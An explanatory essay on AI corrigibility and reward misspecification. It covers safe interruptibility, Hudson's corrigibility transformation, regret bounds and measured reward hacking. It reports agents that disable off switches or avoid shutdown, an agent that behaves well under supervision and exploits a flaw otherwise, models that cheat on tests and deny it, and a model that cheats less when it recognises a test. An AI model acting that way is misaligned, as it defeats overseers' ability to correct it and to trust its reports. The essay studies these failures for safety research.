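*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) instead assumes that values change smoothly between similar situations, which gives a range rather than a single number. Suppose that in the logs, carrying on after an objection scores 4 on average when the files are ten years old, and there are no such cases for newer files. If the designer assumes that each year of age changes the average by at most 2, the value for seven-year-old files lies between −2 and 10. Shutdown has a value of 0, which falls inside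 that range, so the estimate doesn't settle whether carrying on is better. The width of the range comes from the designer's assumption.

A neural network will produce a single value even for an outcome it has no data on. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured the effect of relying on such estimates. The actions in the training data averaged about 60% to 80% of the maximum size, but the actions with the highest learned values almost always lay at the very edge of the possible range, where there were no data to correct the network.

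The errors also spread, because many learning methods calculate the value of one action partly from the estimated value of the next. An overestimate for an untried action therefore raises the estimates for the actions that lead to it. According to *SMAC* (2026), most methods that learn from fixed data either keep the agent close to actions in the data or lower the values of unfamiliar ones. Such pessimism would make a plain Û-maximiser more willing to stop, but it would give an agent with a correction term too little compensation after an off signal, and so a reason to avoid the signal.

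### Sarsa and Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Many methods keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′, and moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new one. Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, differ in how they value the new state:

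Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b)]

Here γ is the discount on future rewards, and a′ is the action the agent takes next. Sarsa is on-policy because it learns the value of the policy the agent is following. Q-learning, which is off-policy, uses the best available next action, b, even if the agent takes a different one.

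Suppose the archive agent learns the value of each first decision by repeating the job on fresh copies of the archive. It gets Û for carrying out a plan and 0 for stopping, with no discount. After an off signal, staff override its second decision and make it stop. The two methods then settle on different values:

| First decision | Chance that staff leave the agent on | Sarsa | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
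| Listed files only | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Bulk deletion | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Bulk deletion, vaguely reported | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| False alarm | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The Sarsa agent learns that openly reported deletions are usually stopped, so it writes the vague report. The Q-learning agent values each plan as if nobody would stop it, so it reports the bulk deletion openly. Q-learning therefore produces the same choice as an exact ψ, without anyone calculating a correction. But the Q-learning agent has to learn that carrying on after an off signal is worth 10, and it never does if staff override it every time.

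### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how interruptions affect learning. In its example, a warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors. These interruptions lower the average reward for carrying to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners consider carrying more important.

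Discarding the interrupted runs isn't safe either. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is also likely to introduce a bias. In the archive example, if an agent tested the experimental compression program and arranged for staff to stop it after every failure, discarding those runs would leave only successes in its records, so it would value the plan at 50.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy. When someone interrupts the agent, it follows different rules for a while, as if it had chosen to. The paper calls a learning method safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property (Theorem 14) and Sarsa does not (Theorem 15).

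The proof for Sarsa uses a world with two states. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9, or earn 1 by moving to the second. There it earns 1 at each step, or nothing if somebody interrupts it. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions in the second state succeed at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. A small change to the update fixes this. After an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one (Theorem 17).

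These results assume that there are finitely many states and that the agent can get from any state to any other. An irreversible deletion breaks the second assumption, which is why the archive agent had to practise on copies. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of unlimited experience.

The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions can't succeed every time. The company can learn what happens after an ignored off signal only if the agent sometimes ignores one. The success rate can still rise towards 100%. In one schedule that works, the interruption succeeds with probability 1 − 1/√n on the n-th visit to a state, which is 90% on the hundredth visit and 99% on the ten-thousandth. If someone presses the button on each of the first 10,000 visits, the interruption fails about 200 times.

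Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct for the task, so the policy that ignores interruptions is the one people want. They also model interruptions as part of the agent, not the environment, so the agent doesn't learn about the button as something it could disable.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found that the policy an agent learns depends on whether the update uses the action the agent would have chosen or the one it had to take, not on whether the method is on-policy or off-policy. Repaired Sarsa, for example, is on-policy but ends up with the same policy as Q-learning.

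They tested this in a small grid world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which an overseer may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. Q-learning and repaired Sarsa left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled it, as did an evolution strategy, a method that tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward. In a second grid world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but its movements then became erratic. Q-learning and repaired Sarsa drank the whisky because they don't account for anything that changes their actions, including damage they do to themselves.

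In a third test, agents could exploit a flaw in the reward. A supervisor simulated each agent's policy before letting it act, and stopped the agent if it exploited the flaw. Q-learning and repaired Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw openly, and the supervisor kept catching them. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which earned the most reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that got caught are preferable because they make the faulty reward obvious. The archive company benefits from open reports in the same way.

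### The corrigibility transformation

An agent capable enough to worry about will probably know that it has an off switch. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a method for agents that do. Hudson first published it in October 2025 and revised it in August 2026. It covers any update to an agent's goal, with shutdown as one case, and turns an existing goal into a new one in four steps:

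1. Give the agent a free choice to accept or refuse any update people send while it acts. The shutdown button becomes a request.
2. Score each action by the total reward the original goal predicts if the agent takes that action and *refuses* updates. Use this score even if the agent accepts them.
3. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.
4. Make the agent myopic, so that it cares only about its score for the current choice. It gets this score when it chooses an action, before carrying it out.

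Writing Q for the original goal's prediction, the new rewards are:

R(a, refuse) = Q(a, refuse)

R(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ

An agent that can refuse an update for free has no reason to spend effort preventing it. The second step removes the advantage of refusing, and the bonus makes accepting the better choice. Myopia stops the agent from protecting its goal for the sake of future rewards, without making it neglect long tasks, because each score is already a forecast of everything that follows. Since the agent receives the score before the action begins, it also gains nothing by tampering with the forecast or its own goal.

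In the archive, the four plans score 4, 10, 9 and 1 if the agent refuses updates. If it accepts them, a bonus of δ = 1 raises the scores to 5, 11, 10 and 2. The agent therefore reports the bulk deletion and stops if staff object. It doesn't set off the false alarm, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives.

The transformation also avoids managing the news. In the earlier example, an agent could build an arm to shut itself down whenever a coin landed tails. If it refuses shutdown, it expects 5 with or without the arm, so the arm is useless to it. In *defining corrigible and useful goals*, an informal account of the method, Hudson stresses that the agent can really refuse, so its forecast doesn't depend on imagining an unlikely event that kept it running.

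### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson's main result, Theorem 3.1, has two parts and applies to every "basic" goal, meaning one that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has.

First, the transformed goal is corrigible. Guaranteeing that the agent would keep its goal through authorised updates in some set of future situations would not change which actions are best for it now. This is because every score is already calculated assuming refusal, so changing what happens after acceptance changes no score, and a myopic agent has no later rewards to consider.

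The second part concerns performance. An agent with the transformed goal can take the same actions as one with the original goal while always accepting updates, and it expects the same original reward up to the first update signal. This also requires that the same action have the same effects whichever goal the agent has, apart from some chance that an update fails to take effect. The condition would fail if people treated an agent better because they knew it would accept correction, though Hudson expects such exceptions to favour the transformed goal.

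Equal performance here is measured by the original goal. For the archive agent that goal is Û, so the agent remains just as effective at deleting files the company needs.

Under the theorem, an agent that loses no utility by blocking an update has no reason to avoid doing so, so Hudson recommends making any disruption reduce its utility at least slightly. The basic version also doesn't cover other systems the agent creates, so the agent would choose the unstoppable deletion script at 10 over the stoppable one at 9.99. Hudson's extended version lets the agent refuse updates to those systems too, and adds a large penalty for creating any that resist correction. But it assumes that designers know which actions create such systems, and Hudson doubts that anyone can define those actions completely.

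Hudson also assumes that agents judge an action by what it causes, as causal decision theory recommends, rather than by what it is evidence for. A reader objected that language models can follow other decision theories and that training may not favour this one. Hudson thinks training will favour it, but concedes that nobody has a robust way to ensure this.

### Learning the value of refusing

Outside toy problems, nobody can calculate Q exactly. Hudson suggests learning it with a critic, an extra output of the agent's own neural network that predicts total reward. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted reward and the reward that follows. Hudson argues that we can reasonably treat the critic's predictions as the agent's beliefs because the critic draws on the same internal processing as the actor, the part of the network that chooses actions.

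An agent that accepts every update produces no examples of refusal. However, if no update arrives during a run, accepting and refusing have the same result, so that run can train the critic's predictions for both. If an update does arrive and the agent accepts it, the run doesn't show what would have happened after a refusal. The critic can use its own current prediction for refusal instead, but that adds no new information and doesn't correct any error in the prediction.

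Hudson therefore considers some real refusals necessary, both to improve the predictions and to teach the agent that refusing works. Training can start with a mixture of refusal and acceptance and make acceptance steadily more likely. Hudson conjectures that the frequency of refusal could fall to zero. If refusals are independent, people can also repeat an important request, because an agent that refuses 10% of the time would refuse the same request three times in a row only once in a thousand.

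Orseau and Armstrong's learners incur the same kind of loss when they explore, and it can be large. Each time the archive agent carries on with a bulk deletion that staff tried to stop, the company loses 20. Training in a simulation or on a copy of the archive would reduce these losses, but the critic would then learn the value of refusing there, which may differ from its value in the real archive.

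### When the critic is wrong

Suppose the critic underestimates every plan by 12. The accepting versions of the four archive plans now score −7, −1, −2 and −10, and the agent still chooses open bulk deletion, because an error shared by all actions doesn't affect its choice. The correction term is much more sensitive to error, because even a shared error in ψ can lead the agent to hide its plan.

The critic's errors also cannot make refusing look better than accepting, because both scores for a given plan use the same prediction and so always differ by δ. A bad estimate therefore won't make the agent disobey, as long as the agent maximises the transformed reward.

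Errors that differ between actions can change which plan the agent chooses. Open bulk deletion is worth only one point more than the vague report. If the critic overestimates the vague report by 0.6 and underestimates open bulk deletion by 0.6, the agent writes the vague report. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) calls the difference in value between the best and second-best actions the action gap, and shows that an error as small as the gap can make an agent choose the worst action.

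Errors of this kind are likely in the archive because the critic gets less evidence about the outcomes of plans that people stop more often. Suppose the agent tries each bulk deletion 100 times and accepts every off signal. It completes about 10 of the openly reported deletions and 90 of the vaguely reported ones. If the results of each kind have a standard deviation of 4, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of √(16/10 + 16/90), or about 1.33. The true difference is 1, so the critic would rank the vague report first about 23% of the time.

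Bellemare and colleagues propose learning rules that widen the gap by lowering the values of inferior actions. These rules could protect the archive agent's preference for open reporting, but also its preference for bulk deletion over the listed files. If the critic instead underestimated both bulk deletions by 7 points, the agent would choose the listed files, and the company would gain 3.6. An error in estimating Û can therefore accidentally bring the agent's choice closer to what U favors, while a perfect critic would reproduce any mistakes in Û.

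### The experiments

Hudson tested the transformation in two grid worlds. In one, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal, and each tile had a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile represented an authorised shutdown request, which most versions of the agent could refuse, and the other represented an unauthorised shutdown. The agent could disable either tile by taking a detour to press a button. Ideally, it would disable the unauthorised tile and accept shutdown from the authorised one.

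Hudson compared the transformation with four alternatives, training each version 64 times. The standard agent earned 32 points for reaching the goal. Two others also earned 2 or 128 points for accepting a shutdown, and one could not refuse. The table shows how often agents accepted an authorised shutdown and how often they disabled the authorised tile when both tiles were active. The last column comes from a separate test with the authorised tile switched off.

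| Version | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the authorised tile | Reached the goal with that tile off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3% | 10.9% | 98.4% |
| Small shutdown reward | 6.3% | 10.9% | 96.9% |
| Large shutdown reward | 9.4% | 10.9% | 98.4% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 3.1% | 100% |

Since a request arrived only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly every one. Forced obedience gave the agents that couldn't refuse a reason to disable the tile, and most did.

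The comparison with the large reward is less convincing. An agent that gets 128 points for shutting down and 32 for reaching the goal should accept shutdown, and even step back onto the tile to get another request, but these agents refused in 75% of runs. All the agents had begun by practising routes on which they refused shutdown, and the ones with the large reward evidently hadn't learned to collect it. The result is therefore better evidence about this training setup than about large shutdown rewards in general.

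In the second grid world, the agent collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make the agent collect only ripe fruit. With fruit on 60% of the tiles, transformed agents accepted 98% of updates and standard agents accepted 5%. Agents with a large reward for accepting updates accepted 96%, but this fell to 74% when fruit was scarce, while transformed agents still accepted 95%. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit and collected about a third less ripe fruit than standard agents.

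Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models were given coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected this. The models used an available way to avoid shutdown in an average of 73% of runs with the original goal and 1% with the transformed goal. They exploited the tests in about 90% of runs with either goal.

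The prompt for the transformed goal also told the models not to avoid shutdown, so the result mainly shows that they could follow a description of the goal. It doesn't show that training would give them such a goal, a question Hudson leaves for later work. The models became much more obedient, but passing the tests was as poor an approximation of writing good code as before. Hudson acknowledges that an agent that accepts every correction can still do serious damage before anyone corrects it.

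## How errors grow when the agent maximises

The damage an agent can do before anyone corrects it depends on where Û is wrong as well as how wrong it is. A maximiser looks for the outcome with the highest Û, and an outcome may score highest because it is good or because Û overestimates its value. Two approximations with the same average error can therefore lead to very different losses.

### Errors that are small everywhere

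Let ε be the uniform error, the largest gap between Û and U over all outcomes. An agent that maximises Û loses at most 2ε of true utility. To prove this, let x\* be the best outcome under U and x̂ the outcome with the highest Û. The regret is:

U(x\*) − U(x̂) = [U(x\*) − Û(x\*)] + [Û(x\*) − Û(x̂)] + [Û(x̂) − U(x̂)]

Û underestimates x\* by at most ε and overestimates x̂ by at most ε. The middle bracket is never positive, because no outcome has a higher Û than x̂. So the total is at most 2ε. The proof also works for plans with uncertain results, because an average of errors can't exceed the largest one.

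The agent can lose almost the full 2ε. For example, if ε is 1 and two outcomes have true scores of 4 and 2.01, Û may score them 3 and 3.01. The agent then picks the second outcome and loses 1.99.

Now suppose shutdown scores 0 under both functions, and the agent ignores an off signal only if the Û of continuing is above 0. The U of continuing is then above −ε, so wrongly ignoring the signal loses at most ε of true utility. This is half the earlier limit because the shutdown score contains no error. The ideal-case argument, that an agent with the true U can ignore the off switch without doing harm, therefore still approximately holds when Û is slightly wrong.

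In the archive, Û overestimates open bulk deletion by 30 points, so the bound only limits the loss to 60. If nobody can stop the agent, the actual loss is 24, the difference between the listed files at 4 and the deletion at −20. Even a fairly inaccurate Û would prevent this if every score were less than 12 points from the truth, because the listed files would then score above −8 and bulk deletion below −8.

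Small errors can add up over a long task. If utility is the sum of rewards over 10,000 steps and each estimated reward is off by at most 0.01, the estimated total can be off by as much as 100. An agent that maximises this estimate can then get up to 200 less true utility than the best it could have achieved.

### Errors that are small on average

To know ε, a designer would have to check every outcome or assume something about the unchecked ones. Measuring the average error on a sample is much easier, but a small average error gives no comparable guarantee.

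Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes. Û matches the true utility of 999 of them, the best of which is worth 4. It gives the remaining outcome a score of 10, but its true utility is −20. The average error is only 30/1,000 = 0.03, but an agent that maximises Û picks that outcome and gets −20 instead of 4, a loss of 24. Testing Û on a random sample of 100 outcomes has a 90% chance of finding no error.

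In general, with n equally weighted outcomes, the regret can be as high as n times the average error, because all the error may fall on the outcomes that decide the choice. To guarantee a regret below 1 point here, the average error would have to be below 0.001. For the 2^300 possible results of clearing a 300-file archive, the average error would have to be below about 5 × 10^−91.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for learned rewards. A low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there is a realistic distribution of training data for which a reward function with that error can produce high regret.

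The potential loss depends on how rarely the data include the choices an agent might make. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, measure this with a coverage coefficient, C. If the data include each option with equal probability, C is the number of options. Let m be the mean squared error of the learned scores, ignoring any error shared by all options. If some function available to the learner gets the differences between options right, an agent that picks the highest learned score loses at most:

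2 · √((C − 1) · m)

In the example, C is 1,000 and m is about 900/1,000 = 0.9, so the limit is about 60 points.

Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound for cases where none of the available functions is exactly right. Now let m be the mean squared error of the best one. Within certain limits on m and the amount of data, every learning method faces some problem on which its expected loss is at least:

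(1/48) · [√(C · m) + R · √(C · log₂ K / N)]

K is the number of available functions, N is the number of scored examples, and R is the highest possible score. More data shrink the part that contains N but not √(C · m). The hard problem can change as N grows, so the theorem doesn't show that any single problem stays hard. When C is 100 and m is 1, the guaranteed loss of √(C · m)/48 is only about 0.2 points, while the upper bound allows about 20. But both bounds grow with the square root of coverage times error, so increasing C a hundredfold multiplies the potential loss by about ten.

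A lower average error doesn't guarantee better choices. The following example, with one large archive and one small one, restates a case from Lee and colleagues. Every plan scores 6 points more in the large archive, and a careful plan is worth 1 point more than a quick one in both. Staff have done the same number of jobs in each archive, using the careful plan for a quarter of the jobs in the large archive and three-quarters of those in the small one. Careful plans therefore averaged 2.5 points and quick plans 4.5, because most quick plans were used in the large archive. A function that gives careful plans 2.5 and quick plans 4.5 has a mean squared error of 6.75. A function that gives careful plans 1 and quick plans 0 has a mean squared error of 18, but it correctly ranks careful plans higher.

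Learning the *differences* between plans within the same archive avoids this mistake. Lee and colleagues tested this method for choosing among a language model's responses. With 512 scored responses per prompt, learning differences reduced regret by 10% to 24%, depending on which reward model supplied the scores. Learning absolute scores can work better when the data contain few informative comparisons.

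An error concentrated in one place is at least easy to fix once someone finds it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) find such errors by training an agent on a hand-written reward and comparing its behaviour with that of a reference policy. They then learn a correction that mainly lowers the scores of the behaviour people reject. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, their method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. In the thousand-outcome example, one comparison would expose the bad outcome. But the agent first has to produce that outcome, or simulate it well enough for people to judge, and after each repair it pursues the next outcome whose reward is overestimated.

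### Choosing the best of many estimates

Many small errors can mislead an agent too, even if they cancel out on average. Suppose several plans are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each plan's value is off by its own random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The highest estimate will then be too high on average, by about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

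If the plans are equally good, it makes no difference which one the agent picks, though it gets a worse result than it expected. The curse matters more when shutdown is an option. Suppose every plan is truly worth −5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 4. Shutdown is worth 0, so it is the right choice. But the best of 10 plans appears to be worth about 1 on average, the best of 100 about 5, and the best of 1,000 about 8. Each estimate is as accurate as before, but the more plans the agent considers, the more confidently it ignores an off signal.

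The curse also biases the agent towards unfamiliar plans. Say the agent knows that the listed files are worth exactly 4, and it has 100 untried plans that are each truly worth 0. If its estimates for the untried plans have the same errors as before, the highest estimate will be about 10. The agent will pick that plan and get 0 instead of 4.

The standard remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for plans of its kind, and to pull noisier estimates further. If the true values of plans vary as much as the errors do, the agent should halve each estimate's distance from the average. With the right correction, the plan that looks best is, on average, worth its estimate. The designer needs to know how much true values vary and how large the errors are, and a wrong assumption about either leaves some of the bias.

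In that case the agent still benefits from searching. The best of 100 plans is usually a good plan with some luck in its estimate, and its true value keeps rising as the agent considers more plans. This changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Extreme scores then come mostly from extreme errors.

Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and Û is exact except for one plan in a thousand. A corrupted record replaces that plan's score with a large random number unrelated to the plan's true value.

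| Plans considered | Chance that none is corrupted | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.00 |

Searching through 100 plans works better than searching through 10, but searching through 10,000 works only about as well as choosing at random. The result would be worse than random if the corrupted scores tended to belong to harmful plans.

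### Features that Û leaves out

Û can also be wrong because it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a world with limited resources in which U depends on several features and Û depends on only some of them. The paper gives conditions under which an agent that keeps increasing Û eventually makes U arbitrarily low.

Suppose the company has 10 units of storage. It can leave s units free and use the other r = 10 − s to keep records available. The functions are:

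U = log₂ s + log₂ r

Û = log₂ s

At the start, s is 1 and U is 3.17. As the agent frees more storage, U rises to 4.64 when s is 5, because the company was short of space. U then falls back to 3.17 when s is 9, to about −0.01 at 9.9, and to −6.64 at 9.999. The step from 9.9 to 9.999 adds only 0.014 to Û and lowers U by 6.6. The agent takes this step because Û gives no weight to the records.

The loss has no limit because each remaining record becomes more valuable as the records run out, and because the agent can always trade a little more of r for s. If losing every record lowered utility by a fixed 5 points, the loss could not exceed 5 points. If free storage and records didn't compete for space, ignoring the records would do no harm. A short list of features is therefore most dangerous when the omitted features use the same resources as the listed ones.

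Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by changing Û as the agent works. In this example, maximising Û had done only good by the time s was 5, and somebody who looked at the archive then could tell the agent to stop.

### Limits on optimisation

In both the storage example and the corrupted-record table, U rises before it falls, so an agent that optimises Û less thoroughly can achieve more of U. Designers often impose such a limit by keeping the agent close to a base policy, such as the behaviour of a language model before reward training. The agent chooses a probability distribution P over outcomes to maximise:

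λ · E[Û] − D(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is the base policy's distribution, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and λ sets the strength of optimisation. The solution multiplies the base probability of each outcome by e^(λÛ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the thousand-outcome example, suppose that 500 outcomes are worth 4, 499 are worth 0, and one scores 10 but is worth −20. The base policy picks at random.

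| λ | Chance of the bad outcome | Average Û | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.01 | 1.98 |
| 0.4 | 1.8% | 3.45 | 2.91 |
| 0.7 | 11% | 4.47 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 44% | 6.61 | −6.65 |
| 2 | 99.7% | 9.98 | −19.93 |

The Û column rises all the way down, so an agent or designer who watches only Û can't tell where to stop.

Marklund and colleagues use the same objective in their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about U or the environment. If some of these policies may be better than others, then for any positive information budget, some Û within the budget and some λ above 0 beat P₀ on average. This is compatible with their information bound, because that bound concerns an agent that maximises without limit. Theorem 3 proves that a suitable Û and λ exist but doesn't show how to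 find them. We can calculate the best λ in the table, which is just under 0.4, only because we know U.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves regret bounds for agents that learn under this kind of penalty when no available reward function is exactly right. The algorithms must be given the uniform error of the best available function in advance. The bounds compare the agent with the best policy under the same penalty, so they don't include reward lost because of the penalty itself.

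The penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an outcome with a corrupted score of 1,000,000. Raising that chance to 1% adds about 10,000 to the expected Û but only about 0.08 to the divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can stay close to the base policy and reach an arbitrarily high Û while doing no better than the base policy on U.

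Early stopping ends training before the agent has fully optimised Û. To know when to stop, the designer has to notice when U starts to fall, which requires a separate measure of U, such as fresh human judgements. Marklund and colleagues point out that early stopping and staying close to a base policy both limit how much the agent learns about its environment, and so how much good it can do.

If an agent uses Û only to rank outcomes, the size of an overestimate is irrelevant. In the thousand-outcome example, an agent that drew seven outcomes at random and took the one with the highest Û would average a U of 3.80, well above the best result from the divergence penalty. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes an agent that picks at random from a top fraction of the base policy's choices as ranked by Û, for example the top 10%. In the example, that top 10% contains 99 outcomes worth 4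 and the bad one, so the agent averages 3.76. Such an agent is at most ten times as likely as the base policy to cause any particular disaster, however wrong Û is. The base policy must be safe enough that a tenfold increase is acceptable. An agent that draws 1,000 outcomes and takes the best has no such protection in practice, and averages about −11.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask what a designer can guarantee from the correlation, r, between Û and U under the base policy. They say reward hacking occurs when r is positive but optimising Û leads to a lower U than the base policy achieves. Their method subtracts a penalty from Û. The penalty grows as the agent's behaviour departs from the base policy, and shrinks as r approaches 1.

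Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, choose the policy that does best under the worst U consistent with that correlation. They prove that the improvement in U over the base policy is at least:

r · z − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − z²)

The improvement is measured in standard deviations of U under the base policy. z is the increase in average Û, measured in standard deviations of Û under the base policy. χ² measures the change in behaviour and equals the sum of P(x)²/P₀(x) over all outcomes, minus 1.

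In the thousand-outcome example, r is 0.90, which most people would consider a good approximation. If the agent always picks the top-scoring outcome, z is 3.97 and χ² is 999. The formula gives a change of −10.4 standard deviations, or about −22 points, which matches the actual fall in U from 1.98 to −20. If the agent instead spreads its choices evenly over the 500 outcomes that score 4, z is 0.99 and χ² is 1. The formula guarantees a gain of at least 1.7 points, and the actual gain is 2.0.

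An agent following this method would spread its choices. It would not settle on any single outcome worth 4, because the correlation does not rule out that this outcome is the bad one. χ² is also more sensitive than the Kullback–Leibler divergence to rare outcomes. Raising the chance of the one-in-a-million outcome to 1% gives a χ² of about 100.

The weak point is r, which the designer has to calculate from true scores for a sample of the base policy's outcomes. A sample of 100 has a 90% chance of missing the bad outcome. If it does, the estimated correlation is 1, so the penalty disappears and the agent picks the bad outcome. A cautious designer can use a lower value, but has to guess how much lower. Like off-policy estimates, Liu and colleagues' guarantee requires overlap, so the agent can never do anything the base policy never does. That rules out the novel strategies that people may want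 a very capable agent to find.

In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had higher worst-case rewards than the earlier method's policies. Their performance also varied less as the correlation between Û and U changed.

### How often models exploit their objectives

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early measurement of these effects in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When a language model generated several answers and the small reward model picked the best, the large model's score roughly followed d · (α − β · d), where d is the square root of the divergence from the original language model, and α and β are fitted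 constants. The score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

More recent work mostly counts how often an agent finds an unintended way to get a high score. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this reward hacking too, but doesn't require a comparison with a base policy. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the problem. When asked, the same models disavowed cheating and showed they knew users didn't want it. A model can therefore contain a lot of information about U and still act on a worse approximation of it.

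Hacking rates depend heavily on the task. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of runs and never won normally. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. As in Hudson's coding tests, the models could not succeed without cheating, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary work.

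Newer models still do this. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures the two functions separately, using text versions of small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. In several of these worlds, frontier models earned a high visible reward and failed the hidden objective without any training on the task. Reinforcement learning didn't correct this in smaller models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because they settled on a rewarding strategy before they found the safe one. In a test of whether agents interfere with interruption, high scores on the hidden objective came from models that had misunderstood the environment.

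The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and covers more ordinary tasks with it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. One agent had to free space in a shared build cache, where programmers keep files for reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report, much like the archive agent.

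Among the 20 models Gray Swan tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. These rates measure how often a model makes a bad choice, but not how much damage the choice does. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs and loses 1,000 points each time does more damage on average than one that cheats in 60% of runs and loses 10.

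The two Anthropic models differ in another set of tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers only one environment. But if the effect is general, a model that recognises a test will cheat less there than in real use, so the test will underestimate how often it cheats.

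Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't turn them into a rate without knowing how many tasks went well.

When agents share their work, only one of them has to find the flaw in Û. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. The share was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated,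 compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

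## Replacing one approximation with a range of candidates

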